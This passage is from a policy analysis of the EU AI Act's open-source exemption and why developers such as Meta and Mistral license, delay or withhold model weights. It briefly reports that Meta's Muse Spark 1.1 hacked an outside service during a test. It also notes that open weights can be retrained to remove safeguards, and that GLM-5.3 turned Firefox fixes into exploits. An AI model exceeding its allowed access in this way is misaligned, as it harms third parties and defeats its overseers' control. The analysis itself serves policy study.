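Mistral's explanations for its licences do not mention the exemption. According to its announcement, the company released Large 3 openly to support developers and "collective progress". *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) attributes the Apache licence to the company's commitment to open, accessible and customisable AI. Mistral gives even less explanation for its restricted licences. The *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* page mentions exceptions for companies with large revenue but does not explain them.

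Mistral's executives have described openness as a selling point. Inc. Russia reports that the company wants to position itself between closed systems, which a supplier or government can switch off, and open ones, which mostly come from China. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, also argued that outsiders can check an open model more easily. Customers with these concerns need the weights, but most of them do not need the right to resell access. The Large 4 licence meets their needs, but it does not give Mistral the relief from EU rules that a fully permissive licence might bring.

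If a developer doesn't mention the exemption, that is only weak evidence that the exemption didn't affect its choice of licence. A company gains little by telling customers that it chose a licence to reduce paperwork, and its lawyers may have raised the exemption privately. The timing of licence changes and the terms that developers chose to keep are better evidence.

### Open labels without transparency

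Critics worried early on that the exemption would reward open licensing without transparency. *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller's analysis of the political deal on the Act for the European think tank Open Future, argued that well-run open-source projects gain little from a waiver of documentation duties because they document their models anyway. The waiver is more useful to a developer who would rather not document anything and can get it by attaching an open licence. Keller concluded that open models could end up less transparent than proprietary ones. He proposed dropping the exemption for general-purpose models and keeping the separate one for finished AI systems.

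*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) examined more than 45 text and image generators and found that many described as open source had published little beyond their weights, a practice it called open-washing. Developers were especially reluctant to disclose training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected that if legal relief under the Act depends mainly on a licence, companies will focus their lobbying on what counts as an open licence. They proposed grading how open a model is on 14 aspects, including data, code, documentation and access.

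The European Open Source AI Index applies this approach to current models, and Large 3 does badly in it. As of April 2026, the index's entry, *Mistral Large 3* (2026), credits Mistral with publishing the weights and using Apache 2.0. It found no training code, research paper, or information on the data for either the main training run or fine-tuning. It also says the model card mostly explains how to run the model, but this judgement may be unreliable because the entry links to the model card of a different company, MiniMax.

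Microsoft, which offers Large 3 to its cloud customers, calls the same model "fully open". That is defensible under the AI Act's definition, which depends mostly on the licence and the public weights, but wrong under the Index's definition, because nobody outside Mistral could repeat the training.

Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the Index on the day Mistral released Large 3, accused the company of open-washing. He argued that without documented data, outsiders cannot properly evaluate the model or test whether it complies with the law. He also complained that such releases draw attention away from more open projects like the Swiss model Apertus. Both models have Apache licences and are probably below the compute line, so the exemption gives Apertus no additional relief for publishing far more about its data.

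The Index's full list shows that a model's licence is a poor guide to its transparency. Of about 120 model families, Apertus is fourth, gpt-oss is about halfway down, and Large 3 is near number 100, a few places below Llama 3.1, which has a restricted licence. Alibaba's Qwen is lower still. The Index does not label the list as a ranking, but it appears to be one, because research projects that publish their data are at the top and Lumo, an assistant that the Index's editors call the least open of all, is last.

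These ratings confirm that developers can meet the licence condition while disclosing very little, but they do not show that the exemption caused the low disclosure. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found the same practice before any of the duties applied, and the Index traces it back to Google's BERT in 2018. Mistral disclosed about as little about the training data for its Apache-licensed models of 2023. Evidence for Keller's prediction would have to show that developers disclosed less after August 2025 than before, or that they adopted an open licence and stopped documenting their models.

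The criticism also overlooks what the public learns. Keller is right that regulators may learn less about an exempt model than about a closed one, but researchers and ordinary users will usually learn more. The exemption waives documents that are for regulators and downstream companies, not for the public. A closed developer can supply those documents without informing anyone else, while an exempt developer has to describe its model publicly.

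Critics complain most about training data, and the exemption still requires developers to publish a summary of it. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the websites from which they collected the most material, although smaller companies can give a shorter list. This is much less than the data itself and would not let anyone reproduce a model, but it would give outsiders more information than the Index could find about Large 3.

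Mistral released Large 3 four months after this duty began, so the summary was due on the day of release. The empty entry in the Index could mean that Mistral had not published a summary, that it had published one where the editors did not look, or that the editors did not consider a summary sufficient. If the summary was missing, the exemption was not the reason. A more likely explanation is that the Commission still had no power to fine anyone over those gaps when the Index recorded them in April 2026.

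## Why developers withhold weights or exclude the EU

Besides restricting a model's licence, developers can bar people in the EU from using the weights or not publish them at all. Meta has done both. It blamed European regulation when it excluded EU users, but its complaint at the time was mostly about privacy law. The reasons that Meta, OpenAI and Google have given for keeping strong models closed would apply even without the AI Act. Mistral, by contrast, previewed a model that is probably above the compute threshold and published the weights about three weeks later.

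### Meta's exclusion of EU users

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, but not in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes the company's reason as "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The headline attributes the decision to privacy rules, which fits Meta's situation better than attributing it to the AI Act, which was about to enter into force. In June, the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta on behalf of the whole EU, had asked the company to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

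Meta excluded the EU from part of its Llama 3.2 release in September 2024. The use policy for the two multimodal models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, denied the licence to anyone living in the EU and to any company based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. The text-only models in the same release had no such restriction. Meta put the same clause in the policy for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because every Llama 4 model is multimodal, developers in the EU could not license any of them.

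The systemic-risk duties are a poor explanation for this. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B to Europeans in the same month as its announcement, although it had trained that model with almost four times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The larger multimodal Llama 3.2 model, which it withheld, was based on a 70-billion-parameter text model trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and was probably below the threshold even after the extra training on images. If Meta had been worried about the threshold, it would have withheld the 405B model and released the smaller one.

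The exclusion did not extend to the United Kingdom, which kept a close copy of the EU's privacy law after Brexit but has nothing like the AI Act. The lack of such an act could explain the difference, but so could privacy regulation, because Meta resumed its plans to train on British users' posts in September 2024, after talks with the regulator there, while its plans in the EU stayed on hold until the following spring.

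That explanation is weaker for Llama 4. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on Europeans' public posts, yet it released Llama 4 that month with the exclusion still in the license. It may have kept the clause because a legal challenge was likely, or because it had settled the terms earlier. The AI Act may also have influenced the decision, since its duties for general-purpose models would take effect four months later.

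If Meta wanted to escape those duties, the clause was probably too narrow. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer is not the provider in the EU if it clearly rules out both distribution and use there, including use inside other companies' products. If another company then brings the model to Europe in a product, that company becomes the provider. Meta's policy allows an American company to build Llama 4 into an app and offer the app to Europeans, so Meta has not ruled out use in the EU.

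### Who signed the Code of Practice

Meta's opposition to the AI Act itself became clear in July 2025, when it refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. He did not argue that the Code was harder on open models than on closed ones.

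Refusing to sign the Code of Practice spared Meta some paperwork, but Meta kept all its legal duties because the Code is only one way to show compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories fill in a standard form for each model, covering its licence, design, data, compute and energy use, and keep it for at least ten years. They don't need to do this for openly licensed models without systemic risk. If it had signed, Meta would have had to complete the form for Llama 4, because the model's licence does not qualify for the exemption.

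Most of Meta's competitors signed the Code. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Some of these companies publish weights and some do not, so openness does not explain who signed. In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone the rules for two years, but Mistral signed the Code within weeks.

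Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation. So at least one developer of large models objected less to the duties that apply above the compute threshold than to those that apply to every provider, including those covered by the open-source exemption.

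The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They based this on the Act's definition, which refers to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop matching that definition. An open-model developer that crosses the threshold without matching the most advanced models would then face procedures designed for much stronger competitors. This is a better argument for moving the threshold than for treating open models differently, since a closed developer of the same size would have the same problem.

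### Meta closes Muse Spark, then opens Muse Glimmer

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first model without open weights. The public could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and Meta gave selected customers a private preview of the API.

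EU law is an unlikely reason for Meta's decision to withhold the weights, because Meta withheld them everywhere. With Llama, it had published weights while denying Europeans a licence, and it could have done so again. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also signalled the change nine months earlier, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. At about the same time, he told investors that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors.

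Meta's commercial reasons for keeping models closed had also grown stronger. *Life After Llama*, an article on the company's change of strategy, reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions. It interprets Muse Spark as an investment in the capabilities that Meta's own products need. Llama was also no longer bringing Meta much prestige. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the reception of the Llama family "middling". With an expensive new laboratory and less to gain from openness, Meta had enough reason to keep a model closed even without the AI Act.

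Zuckerberg promised on the day of the release that the Muse family would include new open models. Four months later, Meta announced a renewed focus on open weights, released a small model called Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 10 August 2026).

Muse Glimmer is the clearest sign that Meta has changed its approach to Europe. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold and grants the same rights in the EU as elsewhere. The model also accepts images, and Meta had withheld such models from European developers since 2024. With 30 billion parameters, it would stay below the compute threshold unless Meta trained it on more than 55 trillion tokens. It therefore very probably qualifies for the exemption,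 provided Meta has met the publication conditions.

Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. If the AI Act had caused Meta's earlier exclusions of the EU, the company would probably have become more cautious by then, but it became less cautious. The exemption may have made the decision slightly easier, but Meta gave different reasons. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI*, Zuckerberg used the launch to ask the American government to give open models more freedom.

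Meta was slower to publish the weights of its stronger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3, it still only planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 and had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. This was at least three weeks after the August promise, since Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, compared version 1.3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.

The Next Web calls the decision about version 1.3 "a compliance decision" in Europe. This is only partly true if the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, because the exemption no longer applies and releasing the weights could change only the work of managing systemic risk. The Next Web also reports that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during a test, which would make a careful company hesitate to release a successor's weights, since it could not take them back. Publishing the previous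 version while keeping the newest one closed also preserves Meta's lead over anyone who builds on its weights, much as the economic models would predict.

### Mistral's three-week delay

Mistral released Large 4 in two stages. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview through its own platform but withheld the weights. Meanwhile, The Tribune reported, it tested the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities". Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that these testers were to receive a version with fewer safety restrictions. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can retrain it to remove the restrictions.

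Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. By then it had tested the model with governments and companies and improved it, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told reporters that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He meant this partly as an advantage, since no supplier can then cut customers off.

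Mistral attributed the delay to unfinished security tests. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also quotes the company as saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight", so the model itself was unfinished too. Both explanations are probably true. A preview let Mistral sell access and collect test results while it continued training.

The delay would also fit the Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, and its examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and initially withholding the weights. But Mistral did not present the delay as a legal requirement. Apart from the Code, it had ample reason to be careful because it was advertising the model for cyber defence. According to Lautier, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and reports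 that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. Mistral's figure applies to the model as released, not to altered copies.

*Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on Mistral AI's public legal website, classifies both the base version of the company's previous large model and the version trained to follow instructions as a "General Purpose AI Model". The page does not mention systemic risk, which is consistent with the estimate that Large 3 was below the systemic-risk threshold.

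Mistral's documents do not classify Large 4 in this way. Mistral may have calculated that the model is below the threshold. It may instead have notified the Commission and either accepted the systemic-risk duties or argued that the model is an exception. Notifications are not public, and the law does not require Mistral to post the result on its website.

Mistral could plausibly argue for an exception, although its marketing makes that harder. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* reports that Mistral concedes Large 4 trails the most advanced models in areas such as programming, and in its model card Mistral ranks Chinese open models higher overall. In cybersecurity, however, Mistral claims a place in the top five of an independent index and a score of 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The Commission could cite those claims in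 response, because cyberattack is one of the systemic risks that the Code asks providers to examine.

The three weeks did not postpone any duties, because selling API access already counts as placing a model on the market. If Large 4 has systemic risk, the duties applied from the preview on 6 October at the latest.

Large 4 is therefore good evidence that a European developer can publish a model of this size quickly. Mistral could easily have stopped after the preview if it had decided that publishing the weights under the Act was too risky, but it went ahead. It is not yet clear whether such a developer can comply at a reasonable cost, because nobody outside Mistral and perhaps the Commission knows which duties the company has accepted.

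### Why OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed

When OpenAI launched its first commercial API in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, it gave three reasons for preferring to sell access to its models: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most outsiders to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. All three still apply to its strongest models, and the first has become far more important as training costs have risen.

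Misuse was again a concern when OpenAI returned to open weights. Altman postponed the gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety tests, because the company could not withdraw the weights once it had published them. He didn't mention EU rules. OpenAI could also have trained gpt-oss with at least three times as much compute without reaching the exemption's compute limit. If it had wanted to publish the strongest model that the exemption covers, it would probably have used more compute.

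Google gave a different argument when it launched its open Gemma models in February 2024. It acknowledged that publishing weights is irreversible, but considered the added risk negligible because people could already get more capable systems. This argument supports releasing models that are behind the leaders, but not Gemini, Google's strongest line. Google has been less direct about why Gemini stays closed. It sells access to Gemini through its cloud business and builds the model into its search engine and office software, so publishing the weights would give competitors a model that Google earns money from.

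OpenAI and Google both release small models openly and keep large ones closed, which is the split the exemption rewards. But OpenAI's reasons predate the Act, and Google bases its argument for Gemma on how capable other open models are, not on how much compute Google used. Neither company bars European developers from its open models.

### The industry's case against the rules

The argument that European rules deter open release predates the duties. In August 2024, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of Spotify, warned in a joint essay that regulating theoretical harms of open-source AI in advance would stifle innovation. Their main example was again privacy law. They complained that regulators had told Meta to delay training on public posts but could not agree on what the law required.

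The argument, applied to the AI Act, is that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, but the Act still holds it responsible for systemic risks for as long as the model is on the market. A company that cannot predict what regulators will expect will therefore keep the model closed or release it only outside the EU. The argument is coherent, but Meta's exclusions of the EU support it only weakly, because they affected a multimodal model that was probably below the systemic-risk threshold.

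The largest public statement in favour of open weights, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, does little to explain why developers withhold weights or exclude the EU. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and reads the letter as an attempt to dissuade the American government from banning or limiting open-weight models. The signatories include Meta, Mistral and Nvidia. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed.

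The signatories argue that open weights create competition, protect customers from depending on a single supplier, and let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique. The letter mentions neither the AI Act nor the EU, so it is not evidence that European duties have kept any particular model closed.

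In one passage relevant to the European argument, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This supports the idea that the same duties could cost more for open models, though the signatories see it as a reason to give defenders good models as well, not to prohibit open weights.

### Whether the same duties cost more for open models

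The text of Article 55 binds open and closed models alike, so defenders of the Act can argue that it gives developers no reason to withhold weights. The table uses the measures in the Code's safety chapter to compare the work required for each type of model.

| Duty | What changes once the weights are public | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model | Testers have to consider versions that outsiders have retrained | Higher |
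| Reducing risks | The developer cannot filter requests or block users on other people's computers | Higher, and sometimes impossible |
| Tracking and reporting incidents | The developer has no usage records for copies that others run | Unclear |
| Protecting the weights | Under the Code, this duty ends when the developer publishes them | Lower |

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives an idea of what the additional evaluation involves. Before publishing the weights, the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level in its internal policy. OpenAI did this voluntarily, for a model well below the threshold. The test took specialist staff and computing time, but it was a one-off and evidently didn't prevent the release.

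Monitoring for misuse could be a reason either to withhold weights or to release them. A developer with a closed model can search its records for attempts to build malware, while a developer with an open one has to rely on user reports, public forums and samples of known malware, which give a less complete picture. But monitoring an open model may also cost less, because the developer doesn't have millions of conversations to examine and can only report the incidents it finds out about.

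Open developers save money on security. A closed developer has to guard its weights against theft for as long as it keeps them. Under the Code, Mistral could stop protecting the weights of Large 4 on the day it published them. The Code's security commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Large 4 might have met that condition even before publication, given the stronger Chinese models, although Mistral's claim to lead them in some cyber tasks complicates the comparison. Good protection against skilled thieves is expensive, so for some companies this saving could outweigh the cost of the additional tests.

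For moderately capable models, it isn't obvious that the systemic-risk duties cost open developers more overall than closed ones. The difference is much larger for a model that could seriously help someone carry out an attack. A closed developer can screen requests, verify customers and suspend accounts, which may reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable only because of those measures, the developer can't publish the weights and still comply, however much it spends. In that case, Article 55 effectively prohibits open release, though it contains no explicit ban.

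This would be the intended result of a safety rule rather than a defect in the exemption. The industry's argument is also strongest here, because a developer may not know in advance whether the Commission will agree that the risk is low enough. So far the difficulty is mostly theoretical. None of the four companies has publicly cited Article 55 as its reason for withholding a particular model's weights, and Mistral published a model with notable hacking capabilities after a few weeks of tests.

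### Keeping a model in-house

The Act still applies to a model whose weights are withheld. A company also places a model on the EU market when it sells access through a programming interface or builds the model into an app that Europeans use. If Meta offers Muse Spark to its European users, it has the same duties for that model as it would if it published the weights.

Using a model only within the company does not always avoid the Act's duties for models either. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret its articles, these duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to summarise its own meetings meets both conditions, but a social network that uses one to decide which posts to delete meets neither, even though its customers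 never use the model directly.

The hardest cases involve models used to make other models. Meta used the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth to train Maverick, which it published. Meta could argue that this was development work, since the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. A regulator could reply that Behemoth was essential to a product that others now use. The courts have not settled the question. If the large model counts as purely internal, a developer that distills it into a smaller model below the compute threshold, and publishes only the smaller one, could have no systemic-risk duties for either.

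## What the incentives mean for the spread of capable models

Companies in the EU can already download models only months behind the best closed ones, and most of the strongest of these come from China. If one developer reacts to the AI Act by training a smaller model or keeping its weights private, users can usually switch to another developer's. The incentives therefore affect which capable models spread, and with what checks, more than whether such models spread at all.

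### The strongest open models

In October 2026, Mistral Large 4 ranked eighth among open-weight models, behind seven Chinese ones, on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from its tests of AI models. By mid-November, an American model from the start-up Thinking Machines had joined the leaders.

The table shows eight models from that ranking. The last column gives the amount of training data, calculated from the active parameters, at which the main training run would reach 10^25 FLOP.

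| Model | Country | Index score | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens needed to reach the line (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | 46 | 104 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | 16 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | 32 | 40 | 42 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | United States | 31 | 17 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | China | 30 | 42 | 40 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (InclusionAI) | China | 30 | 25 | 67 |
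| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 52 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | China | 20 | 27 | 62 |

If these models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, as is typical of large open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above the compute threshold. The models from DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and InclusionAI are probably below it, unless reinforcement learning took about as much compute as the main training run. Those three score higher than Mistral Large 4, which is probably above the threshold. So a model that may not require a risk assessment can be more capable than one that does.

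The ranking depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses a different statistical method, and all twelve entries it listed in late November were Chinese.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

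The real gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026.

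By these estimates, one developer's decision to withhold a model has a limited effect, because someone who wants the same capability in downloadable form will probably get it from another developer within a year.

### Who uses them

Much of the evidence on use comes from the OpenRouter marketplace. Chinese open models accounted for 1.2% of use there in late 2024 and nearly 30% in August 2025, according to a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by Digital Journal. Human Progress reports that among American companies using the marketplace, the Chinese share has been above 30% every week since early February 2026 and has reached 46%.

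OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices and switch often, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Downloads are more evenly split. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%.

Many people use Chinese weights under another name, and counts of the original models miss this use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

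The Financial Times reported in *Companies turn to Chinese AI models to cut costs* (2026) that companies in Europe and America were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, flexible and increasingly capable. Siemens is the best-known European user. According to a summary by the Greek outlet LiFO, it uses tools from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside models from American laboratories, Nvidia and Mistral. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports that Siemens is also building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal.

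The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with Mistral's in May 2026 and dropped Mistral in October. It now uses open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports that the change roughly halved Ecosia's costs, by the company's account. Its chief executive, Christian Kroll, said Mistral was a year behind its competitors and complained about server problems.

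Most German companies have not followed. The industry association Bitkom surveyed 603 companies and found that 2% of those using AI used DeepSeek and 1% used Qwen, compared with 76% for OpenAI, according to etailment's *Deepseek* (2026). Mistral's share was zero. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) concludes that Chinese AI is practically irrelevant to German business. The survey may miss companies that buy software without knowing which open model runs inside it, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Companies gave data protection and cybersecurity as their main reasons for avoiding Chinese AI.

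### More capability below the same line

The compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, while better data, more efficient architectures, better training methods and distillation have let developers train equally capable models with less compute. As a result, developers can train more capable models each year without crossing the threshold.

The table is for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the time until it takes only 10^23 FLOP, roughly the minimum for a general-purpose model.

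| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained at today's systemic-risk threshold with about a ninth of the compute. It could then improve on that model and still stay under the threshold. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it drops below the minimum for a general-purpose model in under three years. A model trained with so little compute would normally escape even the copyright and training-summary duties.

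The rates are very uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The sixfold rate is slightly above that range. But the data ended in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so progress may have sped up or slowed since.

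Comparing individual models does not narrow the range much. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek V3 scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute 21 months later, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 2.9-fold a year. But DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute only three months later. That difference must come more from how the two companies train models than from a few months of general progress.

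A model trained with too little compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk can now score higher than the original GPT-4, which would be presumed to pose it. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Moonshot trained it with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter of the compute behind GPT-4.

This is partly intentional, since the Act targets the most advanced models, and neither GPT-4 nor Kimi K2.5 is now among them. But a capability does not become harmless when stronger models appear. A model that could help someone write malware still can, although defenders may have better tools by then.

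### If developers train below the line

A developer that uses less training compute to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold deprives users of little capability. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer that stops at 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25 can make up the difference in about two months. One that would have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls about a year behind.

Safety oversight changes much more abruptly than capability at the threshold, because a developer that stops there has no systemic-risk duties. Developers planning to go slightly over the threshold are the most likely to stop at it, and their models then avoid a full risk assessment while being only very slightly less capable.

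Users in the EU still get the weights and may benefit, since smaller models are cheaper to run. The main losers are those who would have relied on the assessment, such as the public and companies building on the model.

### If developers change their licences

Below the line, the exemption rewards permissive licences, which give more businesses access to a model. In August, for instance, the French company Mistral AI (2026) announced that it would offer GLM-5.2, a model from Beijing-based Z.ai, on its own platform. Customers can choose to have it run in Europe, under the same service commitments as Mistral's own models.

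Permissive licences also make users less dependent on the original developer. CEPA, a think tank, urges governments to watch for Chinese developers using licence agreements abusively against their users. A developer can do little of this under an MIT licence.

A restricted licence limits lawful users but does little to stop misuse. A bank will comply with a limit on revenue or hosting, but a criminal can download the same files and ignore it. Developers who restrict a licence to protect their sales therefore reduce competition without making the model much safer.

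The choice of licence does not affect which models need a risk assessment, since that depends on the compute line.

### If developers withhold the weights

When a developer keeps a model closed but sells access in the EU, most customers can still use it. People who need to run the model themselves or examine it closely lose out, such as hospitals with confidential records and researchers who want to study the weights.

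The EU's own scientists are among these researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing such models. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, the research centre runs them on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with the developers. The cybersecurity agency also has access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only with the companies' consent. Open weights let public bodies test a model even if its developer had no duty to test it.

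Withholding weights makes misuse easier to control, but customers who insist on their own copy may switch to another developer's weights. Given current rankings, they will often choose a Chinese model, possibly one below the threshold for a required risk assessment. The safety benefit then depends on how much more dangerous the withheld model is than its replacement, and on how long that difference lasts.

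### If developers leave the EU out

An exclusion clause like the one in Meta's Llama 4 licence mainly affects those who follow it. European universities and companies cannot legally build on the model, but once the weights are public elsewhere, others can copy them to sites that Europeans can reach, and anyone willing to break the licence can download them within minutes.

Europeans can also use the model legally through another company's product. That company may then become the provider and, if the model is above the threshold, take on the systemic-risk duties. It may have no record of how the model was trained and be less able to test it than the original developer was. If someone downloads the weights for private use, nobody has the duties of a provider.

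Excluding the EU from a release therefore does little to keep a dangerous model out of Europe, though it does effectively prevent European businesses from using the model. It could also strengthen developers that stay in the EU market, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories.

### Competition and independence

Wider access to open models puts downward pressure on prices. Dezernat Zukunft, a German think tank, reports that in June 2026 a million tokens cost 24 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.60 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It argues that American laboratories cannot raise prices much while models this cheap are only a few months behind. Open models would then keep prices lower even for companies that don't use them.

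Running a model in-house also protects business secrets. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites a judge's January 2026 order that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. OpenAI could produce them because they were on its servers, whereas a company that runs an open model on its own machines keeps the records itself.

European companies gained another reason to worry about suppliers in June 2026, when the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos stayed restricted to a small group, The Decoder reports. The Economist had already argued for open models as insurance in January, in a leader that Hindustan Times republished as *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*. It said users could keep running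 DeepSeek's weights even if the company failed or America limited access to its own technology.

This insurance covers models people have already downloaded, but not future ones. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce opened a consultation on export controls that could stop foreigners from downloading new open models containing restricted technology. Models already in the public domain would be exempt unless their developers had trained them on sensitive data. Foreigners could still use the restricted models through Chinese websites and apps, but the economist Alicia García-Herrero points out in *¿Qué lecciones debería extraer Europa del creciente control que China ejerce* (El Español, 2026) that this could conflict with European rules on where companies keep data.

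García-Herrero expects such controls to help European open models like Mistral's, because customers would no longer know whether they could download the next Chinese model. A version of the article she wrote with Bertin Martens for Bruegel's *Commentary* concludes that Europe may need to do more to develop its own models. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese weights replaces one dependency with another. The EU exemption does little about this, because Chinese developers can use it too.

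### Capable models without a required risk assessment

The most concrete evidence of danger comes from cybersecurity. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software such as Firefox, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

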